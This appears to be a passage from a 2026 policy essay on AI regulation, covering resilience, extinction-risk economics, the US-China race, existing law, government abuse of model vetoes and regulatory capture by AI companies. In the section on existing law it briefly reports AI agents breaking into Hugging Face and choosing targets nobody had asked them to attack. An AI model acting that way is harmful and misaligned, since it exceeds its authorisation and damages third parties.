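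Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover, instead of restricting who may build powerful AI. Their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, proposes AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and bounties for people who report software flaws. It also proposes screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials to guard against engineered pathogens. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programmers have for years had tools with "superhuman" ability to find software flaws, and that open access to them mostly helped defenders.

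They consider a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing act passed by Congress would do the first two but not the third. They also doubt that licensing would work, because AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors could monitor, and because a single breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat a policy of keeping powerful models in few hands. The claim that AI has no such bottleneck seems too strong for now. Advanced chips are a partial bottleneck, and a shortage of them is holding back Chinese developers, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

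Resilience is also limited because no society recovers from extinction, so it can help only by preventing the events that could cause it. And Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires Congress to pass laws, spend money and coordinate many agencies, which the federal government does badly.

The objection supports a lighter law. Its proponents favor transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research, and they say both camps also agree on auditing. These rules would produce some of the missing evidence. The objection is a much stronger argument against a licensing system that depends on everyone accepting a particular probability of doom.

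### What does delay cost in lives and wealth?

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a law that delays AI will lead to the deaths of people AI would have saved.

The economist Charles Jones, whose later work on safety spending supports the case for acting, weighed such benefits against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He asks how long people should use AI if it makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. They can stop at any time, keep what they have gained and face no further risk.

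Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%. It also takes away 1% of everyone's chance of being alive to enjoy anything. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should then continue as long as:

growth rate > yearly risk × v

Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today. Another year then costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and gains them 10%, so they should continue. But v rises as people get richer, because another car or holiday matters less to them while staying alive still matters a great deal. They should stop when v reaches 10, because the cost then equals the gain.

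How soon this happens depends on the utility function, which describes how much well-being people get from consumption. The number γ (gamma) measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of money can raise. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, then v is 6 + ln c when γ is 1, 7c − 1 when γ is 2, and 6.5c² − 0.5 when γ is 3. Setting each equal to 10 gives:

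| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption at that point | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Economists use values across this whole range, so the model can support anything from great recklessness to considerable caution. Its results also depend heavily on the risk: at 2% a year, the cost of another year is 12% of consumption, and people should never start, whatever the value of γ.

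The answer changes again if AI lengthens life. Money is a poor substitute for being alive, but cures repay the risk in the same currency, years of life. Jones examines this with a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting benefits. The highest risk worth accepting is:

1 − (lifetime utility without AI ÷ lifetime utility with AI)

In a simplified version of the calculation, people discount the future at 1% a year and have a 1% chance of dying each year. AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. When γ is 2, lifetime utility is 325 units without AI and 342 with it, so people should accept a risk of up to 5%. If AI also halves the death rate, lifetime utility rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%.

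| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 59% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would justify at most a 7% risk of extinction, so longer lives matter far more than wealth. Someone who expects AI to double lifespans and puts the risk of extinction at 10% could reasonably want to go ahead with it.

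But this gamble is between having AI and never having it, and few proposed laws would force that choice. Most would delay some AI in the hope of making it safer. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would immediately halve that number, a one-year delay would mean 30 million more deaths, about 0.4% of humanity. The delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.5%. A 20-year pause would have to lower it by more than seven points. Both thresholds fall if we count years of life instead of lives, since most people who die of disease are old, and they fall further if medical researchers can keep using existing models during the delay.

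The risk in Jones's gamble is also fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers and societies behave. In his September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Nobody knows whether that is true, and if the extra time did not make AI safer, the delay would cause deaths for no benefit.

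The harm from delaying AI is a reason for lighter laws, or at least for rules that expire unless Congress renews them. It is a weak argument for having no law, because a short delay is worthwhile even if it improves the odds of survival only slightly. People who want a pause of decades have a much harder case to make, and should explain what researchers would do with the time.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

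President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 because "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Anthropic made a more careful argument in May, that democracies must lead in AI because the political systems that lead can shape the rules that govern it. If American law slows American companies and nothing slows their Chinese rivals, the most powerful AI may end up under an authoritarian government that cares less about safety or freedom.

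The American lead is short. Brookings describes China's best models as "several months or more" behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the leading Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

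Amodei wants to slow down, but takes this problem seriously. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that on 6 December he opposed a pause by the United States alone. He would accept a global pause that included China and that each side could verify. He thought the chance of China joining was "very low", but worth testing. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai had read an earlier Anthropic proposal as a plan that would also need both countries.

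If China does not take part, Amodei would have democracies use laws to slow their own companies while also slowing China. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) lists his conditions as controls on chip exports, tighter security at the laboratories, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also expects China to limit its own development somewhat, because AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

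The possible delays explain why he ties these measures together. The law he proposes would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan (Parekh, 2026). If a 90-day wait delayed the next American model by the full 90 days, it would use up a three-month lead. The real delay would probably be shorter, since human researchers and older models could continue the work, but repeated waits would still erode the lead unless China slowed too.

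Others who fear extinction think this plan relies too much on the American lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead lasts. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would give up some of the lead for a chance at a treaty, which is a reasonable trade for someone who thinks the race will probably kill everyone but a bad one for someone who mainly fears Chinese domination.

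The United States and China have begun talks on AI but have settled little. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. A pause would depend on verification because neither side would trust the other's word.

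The race argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. A misaligned American system would kill Americans and Chinese alike, so building it first would gain the United States nothing. RAND adds that a country that manages AI's risks well could overtake an earlier leader that suffers expensive disruptions.

This objection is strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but weak against incident reports, security requirements or brief tests, which take developers little time. Stricter security would even protect the American lead by making models harder to steal. On the whole, the objection supports a different law from the one most safety advocates begin with. That law would combine domestic rules that cause short delays with export controls and an offer to China to go further.

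### Is existing law enough?

American law already punishes fraud, hacking and negligence, whatever tools people use. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" They argue that talk of extinction has produced a mass panic, the worst setting for making policy. They also suspect that AI companies with heavy losses may want a slowdown for financial reasons.

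People have repeatedly greeted new technologies, from the printing press to the elevator and the comic book, with wonder, then fear, then legislation. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that the resulting statutes are often brittle, because lawmakers must guess how a technology will develop and agencies find their own rules hard to update. He argues that general principles last longer, since a court can apply negligence to a chatbot as it once did to a railway, and learn from each case. He does not rule out new laws, but thinks they should be rare, modest and general.

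The break-in at Hugging Face shows how far existing law reaches. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for failing to take reasonable care. If OpenAI had misled customers about its security, the Federal Trade Commission could act against it for deceptive business practices. Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, might cover some harm to users, although courts are still working out how it applies to software. Prosecutors could charge a person who ordered an agent to hack a company, but they generally have to prove intent, and in this case the agents chose targets nobody had asked them to attack.

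Congress wrote the federal anti-hacking statute for a new technology. Dickinson uses it as a case study in the dangers of such laws, but without it, prosecutors would have had to stretch trespass and theft law to cover computers. Many existing laws began as responses to earlier alarms, and some of them are good.

Most of these laws also apply only after the harm, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking a disaster whose damages would exceed its assets. Courts can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous activity, but a plaintiff who claimed that a model had a 1% chance of killing everyone would struggle to show the concrete and imminent injury that federal courts require. Case law also develops slowly. A lawsuit and its appeals can easily take four years, and Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely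 writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Existing antitrust law can discourage caution. It forbids many agreements between competitors, so companies that jointly decided to slow down might be breaking it. Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. Wimbish and Dayen think such coordination could lead to a cartel, and their concern is reasonable, because companies that are allowed to agree on the pace of research could also agree to keep prices high. Allowing agreements on safety but not on prices would require a new law.

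For ordinary harm, then, the argument often supports having no new law. Existing fraud law, for example, will usually cover fraud committed by a chatbot. For a disaster that nobody survives, the argument supports at most choosing a general duty of care, which a regulator can enforce before anyone gets hurt, over detailed technical rules that will soon be out of date. Both the duty and this kind of enforcement are already familiar in law.

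### Could government abuse a power to veto models?

A government that can block a dangerous model can also block one whose answers it dislikes. In May 2026, when the White House was considering a review of new models before their release, the James Madison Institute, a free-market research group in Florida, published *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). It argues that a company that cannot earn money until officials approve its model will concede almost anything to them. Officials might begin by asking for protection against cyberweapons, but a later administration could ask why the model's answers conflict with federal policy.

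Loesel cites China, where the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. In 2023 it required companies to register generative AI services and put them through security assessments. Officials later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety, so the registry became a licensing system. The comparison is imperfect because independent courts and the First Amendment protect American companies. But a company that needs approval this month may still give in rather than spend two years in court.

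Loesel would rely on voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that since 2024 has examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Companies could share models with important new abilities a few weeks early to give the government time to prepare. This would need no new legal powers, but the government would be unable to stop a company that refused to take part or ignored a bad result.

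Even without a licensing law, the executive branch used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). A statute could make abuse harder by limiting officials to a short list of dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and by requiring written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. Automatic approval after a deadline, which Beier and MacCarthy favor, would prevent officials from extracting concessions by stalling. None of this would stop a determined president, but it would give companies and judges specific rules to hold the government to.

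The policy analyst Dean Ball would take most of the judging away from officials. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that frontier AI needs governing and that policing its uses would not be enough, but considers a central regulator too slow and too exposed to politics. Ball's alternative works as follows:

1. Congress lets the government authorize private bodies to set and check safety standards for AI developers.
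2. A developer may choose one of these bodies and submit to its oversight, or stay out.
3. The body certifies developers that meet a heightened standard of care.
4. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

Several oversight bodies would compete, so that better methods could prevail and no single authority could decide what happens to a model. They would oversee whole companies, including models used only internally, because rules for individual models go out of date as developers change how they build them.

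The system rewards developers with protection from lawsuits, which matters most to a company that fears them, and a company has little more to fear once a disaster's damage exceeds its assets. The protection also covers misuse by customers, whereas loss of control might not involve a customer. So the system would give developers good reasons to prevent moderately large harms, but weaker reasons to prevent extinction. Competition between certifiers could also make them lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose which agency rated their securities, so agencies that wanted the business had reason to be generous. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to compete, but these depend on the government supervising the certifiers well, and an administration that wanted to punish a developer could put pressure on its certifier.

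Loesel's warning supports a lighter policy with no new law, while Ball proposes a different law. Congress could also combine private certification with a compulsory minimum, so that every developer had to be examined but could choose its examiner. The government would still need some power over a company that failed its examination, and the risk of abuse would depend on how narrowly Congress defined failure.

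## How can AI companies bend regulation, and how would one tell?

If a law let the federal government block any AI model that failed a test, officials would have to define failure. AI companies would know more about the subject than most of those officials, and they would gain or lose the most from the definition's wording. This could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules gradually come to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's.

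Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of helping companies bend regulation. Opponents of safety laws say that the leading companies want burdensome rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. Supporters say that the companies want weak rules or none. The first charge implies that the companies lobby for strict laws and the second that they lobby against them, so their lobbying record can be used to test both.

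### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of people

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Suppose that dropping a safety requirement would save five companies $200 million each and cost 340 million Americans $10 each. The companies would gain $1 billion and the public would lose $3.4 billion, so the change would be bad overall. But a company that thinks its lobbying has a 5% chance of tipping the decision can expect to gain $10 million from lobbying. A citizen whose letter has a one in a million chance of tipping it can expect to save a thousandth of a cent, and will benefit from other people's letters even without writing one.

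The danger of extinction doesn't change this, even though everyone has a large stake in it. If the requirement cut each person's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, it would be worth $1,000 to each of them at the value of life that American agencies use. But the letter would still be worth only a tenth of a cent to its writer, because it would almost certainly make no difference.

Environmental and consumer groups exist, although this reasoning, taken literally, implies that they hardly should. This is partly because some people see campaigning as a duty and partly because a rich donor can pay for a campaign that millions of people won't fund themselves. The AI safety movement has such donors too. Politico reported in 2024 that the Future of Life Institute, which had organized a letter calling for a pause in AI development, had received $665 million in cryptocurrency.

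George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied Olson's idea to regulation. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the university's Stigler Center, he concluded that compact groups of producers would usually organize better than scattered consumers. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". He listed what an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices.

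Stigler thought that powerful industries would usually prefer controls on entry to cash. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year. The industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer. The Civil Aeronautics Board, another of his examples, had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938. Railroads also used regulation against trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed it 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

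According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of the theory, in which a rule can make people safer and still favor large companies. Large drug makers can afford the tests needed to prove that a medicine works more easily than small ones can, and many small banks closed after Congress tightened banking rules in 2010. Even if AI companies profit from a rule, that does not show that the rule is bad.

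### What one would have to show

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the commission that regulated railroads to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and to grow friendlier to the railroads with age. The letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that industries capture their regulators. They think that people diagnose capture far too readily, often from little more than a suspicious story.

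Daniel Carpenter's own test, in the same book, has three steps:

1. Say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that others could dispute it.
2. Show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry worked for the change, and that its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it.

This test is hard to pass. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reports that the book's editors admit that probably no case satisfies their definition without controversy, and that Stigler's airline regulator comes closest. The first step is especially hard for AI. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging an agency by the aims Congress wrote into its statute, but Congress has not written a safety statute for frontier AI. Someone who thinks the extinction risk is negligible will see a weak law as good policy, while someone who puts it at 10%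 may see the same law as a sellout to industry.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if industry influence makes a rule less useful than it could be but the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the rule does the public net harm. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer.

| | What the industry does | What the public gets |
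|---|---|---|
| Honest persuasion | Gives officials accurate information, including the parts that hurt its case | A better rule than officials would have written alone |
| Weak capture | Gets the rule diluted | A rule worse than it should be, but better than none |
| Strong capture | Turns the rule to its own use | A rule worse than none |

California's 2018 privacy law is a good example of the middle row. According to Dickinson, a wealthy real-estate developer had paid to put a stricter measure on the ballot. Legislators hurried to pass their own bill first, and industry lobbyists worked to weaken it rather than block it, winning vague definitions and useful exceptions. Dickinson presents this as a warning about capture but accepts that the law meaningfully expanded people's rights. Two years later, Californians voted to strengthen it.

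Strong capture of AI safety law would most likely take the form of a weak federal standard that preempts stricter state laws.

Honest persuasion can look much like weak capture to an outsider, because in both cases a company asks for a change and gets it. Suppose a developer convinces a senator that a bill's computing threshold would catch harmless models, and the senator raises the threshold. If the developer's claim is true and it hasn't hidden evidence that smaller models are dangerous, the bill has improved. A senator without independent experts may be unable to tell whether it has.

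### Where the influence enters

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They chose people from government, universities and research or advocacy groups, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

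| Channel | Interviews in which experts named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what to reveal | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
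| Donations and gifts | 4 |

These numbers measure how many experts worried about a channel, not how well it works. They also come from before large amounts of AI money went into the 2026 elections, so donations would probably rank higher today. Most experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence.

**Agenda-setting.** Companies can shape a law before anyone drafts it by persuading officials that some options are unrealistic. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzed six Senate subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It found that senators took up three ideas from the industry: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that light regulation is the American way and strict regulation the Chinese one. Senators sometimes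 dropped the industry's own caveats. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet. In July the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses".

But shared language does not show who persuaded whom. Leach pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke four months earlier. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's own list of 21 witnesses places only eight in the tech industry alone. Blumenthal told the July hearing that a pause was not going to happen, but he and Josh Hawley proposed their licensing system that September. Most of the industry wanted lighter regulation, although Altman had asked for licenses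 in May.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. Their standard is much looser than Carpenter's, since they count hyping a technology as a mechanism, and they say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. Their results also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found by systematic search.

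**Lobbying.** Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. In federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Only part of Meta's total concerns AI, since it also covers issues such as children's safety and taxes. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million for 2025. These sums are small for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

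A company can also lobby through a trade association. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Other experts said the largest members have the most say in an association's decisions. A company can therefore publicly support regulation while its trade association lobbies against it.

**Expertise.** Officials need information that often only the companies have, such as how a model behaved in testing before its release, and the companies can choose which parts to share. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other developers still released such details.

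Companies might also bury an agency in technical material. To see what they actually send, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited, and then compared comments of equal length:

| Who commented | Citations, compared with a business |
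|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times as many |
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |

Businesses mostly cited websites, and cited research articles about 83% less often. They did not cite themselves unusually often. Of the 38 organizations that made more than half of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

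This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with documented evidence in public comments. But a count of citations misses a company's main advantage, which is knowledge that nobody else can cite, such as its own test results. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources over three times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues also left out supplementary attachments and could not measure whether any comment changed a rule.

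Earlier research on other subjects is mixed on whether comments influence final rules. Tran and colleagues describe studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often discuss a comment mainly to protect the rule in court.

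Officials who expect jobs at AI companies may go easy on them while in office. A former top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. In France, Cédric O, a former minister and a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied to exempt it from parts of the European Union's AI Act. Neither case shows that an official went easy on a future employer. The experts disagreed about how much hiring mattered in early 2024, and some expected it to matter more once agencies had rules to enforce.

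Companies also help pay for technical advisers in Congress. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. This difference could be due to regulatory capture or to a better understanding of the subject.

**Research funding.** University researchers often need a company's computers or money to study large models, which gives companies some say over the questions they ask. A company can also fund the posts of academics who already agree with it and invite them onto advisory boards, without changing anyone's opinion. Each academic may be sincere, but policymakers will hear from a skewed selection of them.

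### Does business usually get its way?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with the views of average citizens, affluent citizens and organized interest groups. Once they accounted for the views of the other two groups, the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did.

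Critics replied that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so average citizens often get their way even if they have no influence of their own. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the data in 2017 and found that the middle class and the rich disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. Omar Bashir objected that the original statistical model explained less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes.

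The study also found that even when 80% of the public favored a policy change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Because popular proposals fail so often, the failure of a popular AI safety bill would be weak evidence that companies had bought its defeat.

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues studied lobbying more directly in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They picked 98 issues at random from those that lobbyists were working on, giving more weight to issues with more lobbying, and followed each for up to four years. On about six in ten issues, policy had not changed after four years. The side with more money was hardly more likely to win. One reason is that rich organizations often oppose each other, or share a side with poor ones. Another is that existing policy reflects past contests between the rich and the poor, so money may have shaped it before the study began.

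Defenders of current policy therefore have a large advantage. In Washington this helps AI companies that want no safety law but hurts them when they want something new. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had lobbied for the ban. Baumgartner's results leave out proposals that never became issues, perhaps because agenda-setting had already made them seem unrealistic.

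Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compared the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in several rich countries and found that managers usually got what they wanted as long as voters paid little attention. Politicians deferred to managers' expertise and had nothing to gain by opposing them. When voters paid attention to an issue, as they sometimes did with executive pay, that deference was much less useful to managers.

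Polls in 2026 found that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, but this does not show how much attention they pay to the issue, which is what determines its salience. Even if voters follow the argument over whether to regulate AI, few will follow an argument over what counts as a "critical safety incident". Companies will therefore probably have more success shaping a law's definitions, thresholds and deadlines than preventing the law altogether. California's SB 53 fits this pattern fairly well, since it imposed binding duties but let each developer decide how much risk was acceptable.

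### Do AI companies want rules that shut out rivals?

The argument that regulation protects incumbents starts with fixed costs. An audit that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, but 10% if it is $100 million. An incumbent might happily pay for its audit if the same requirement kept the smaller company out of the market.

Legislators can largely avoid this by exempting small companies. SB 53's strictest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and the same audit would cost a company of that size 2% of its revenue. Stigler himself noticed that politics often favors small firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Building a frontier model also costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the audit would add little to the cost of entering the market.

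Pre-approval is a more serious barrier. If a license takes six months, an established company can keep selling its old model while it waits, but a new one may run out of cash. Rules can also favor one way of doing business over another. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and cut them off, while a company that releases its model for download can do neither. A law that made developers liable for every later use would hurt the second company far more and protect the first from a competitor whose model is free.

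Only three of the experts in Wei and colleagues' interviews mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them played it down. One said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful, which is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars, as it still can. Most of the experts interviewed feared that rules for the industry would be too weak, or that there would be none.

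The companies' own positions mostly point the same way. They often concern SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The governor vetoed it. The table includes Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI startups.

| | Has supported | Has opposed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A federal agency to license the most capable models (2023); federal preemption of state AI laws and a ban on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) | Treating general-purpose AI as high-risk under European law (2022); SB 1047 (2024); pre-approval of models (2025) |
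| Anthropic | SB 53 (2025); a lower computing threshold and compulsory delays between models (2026); tighter controls on chip exports | Parts of SB 1047, including penalties before any harm occurs (2024); a ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) |
| Meta | Freedom to release models for anyone to download | SB 1047 (2024); the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it refused to sign (2025) |
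| Andreessen Horowitz | Rules on the uses of AI instead of its development; a single federal standard | SB 1047 (2024); state laws on how companies develop models |

OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, got many of the changes it wanted, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If the largest developers wanted strict rules as a barrier to smaller competitors, they should have welcomed the bill.

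OpenAI's change of position on licensing fits the theory badly too. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, though he also said new rules should not stop smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers. Two years later he told senators that requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". OpenAI had more rivals by then, so a barrier against them should have been more useful to it.

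The theory fits the companies' proposals on China better. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to ban DeepSeek's models, which were cheap substitutes for its own, and called the company "state-controlled", as Dickinson notes. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. These policies could all be justified on security grounds, but they would also hold back rivals, and Stigler predicted that an industry would ask for policies that do so. These proposals are probably a better place to look for protectionism than safety tests.

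### How to tell sincerity from self-interest

A company can have good and bad reasons for supporting the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers favored closing liquor stores on Sundays, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because it was good for business. We can't judge from the bootleggers' motive whether the stores should close. But legislators rely on companies for information, so it matters whether a company's warnings and reassurances are sincere.

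A company's support for a law is good evidence of sincerity only if a self-interested company would be unlikely to give it. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested. If a sincere company would back a costly rule 60% of the time and a self-interested one 10% of the time, backing it raises the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to 86%. If the rule would cost companies little, and sincere ones would back it 90% of the time and self-interested ones 80%, the chance rises only to 53%.

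By this standard, Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of sincerity, because the company had already published a safety framework of the kind the law requires. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that it has no new expenses and its competitors have to catch up. Proposing compulsory delays and a computing threshold low enough to cover most of its own models is better evidence, because those rules would cost Anthropic much more. But a company risks little by proposing a rule until the rule has a chance of passing, as OpenAI's call for licenses showed. The real test will be whether Anthropic supports a bill with those delays and serious penalties if one comes close to a vote.

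OpenAI's record looks worse. Before Altman asked the Senate for licenses, OpenAI had pressed European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk, as TIME reported in June 2023. It then opposed a state bill, saying Congress should act, and later asked for relief from state laws when Congress had not acted. The company may have honestly changed its mind, since Chinese models improved a great deal in those years. But each move also spared it a binding rule, and an executive who still believed that frontier models needed licenses would have had reason to offer some binding alternative.

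The same test applies to opponents of regulation. Meta gave away many of its models, so it had a commercial reason to fight rules that made open release risky. Its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, also sincerely thought that fears of extinction were misplaced. Either motive would have led to the same lobbying, so we can't tell from Meta's opposition to SB 1047 which one was behind it.

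Andreessen Horowitz says it speaks for small companies. It has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, and it fought SB 1047 even though very few startups could afford to train a model the bill covered. It argued that startups build on models that larger companies release openly, and that the bill would make those companies stop releasing them. This concern is reasonable, but if it were the main reason for opposing the bill, one would expect the firm to support, or at least propose, a similar law with strong protection for open models.

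Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Outsiders can't hear what a company says in private, but they can read its letters about a particular bill and see which clauses it tried to remove. They can also check whether its trade associations lobby against binding laws. A company that wants such a law can press its association to stop opposing it, and leave if the association refuses.

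## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 elections?

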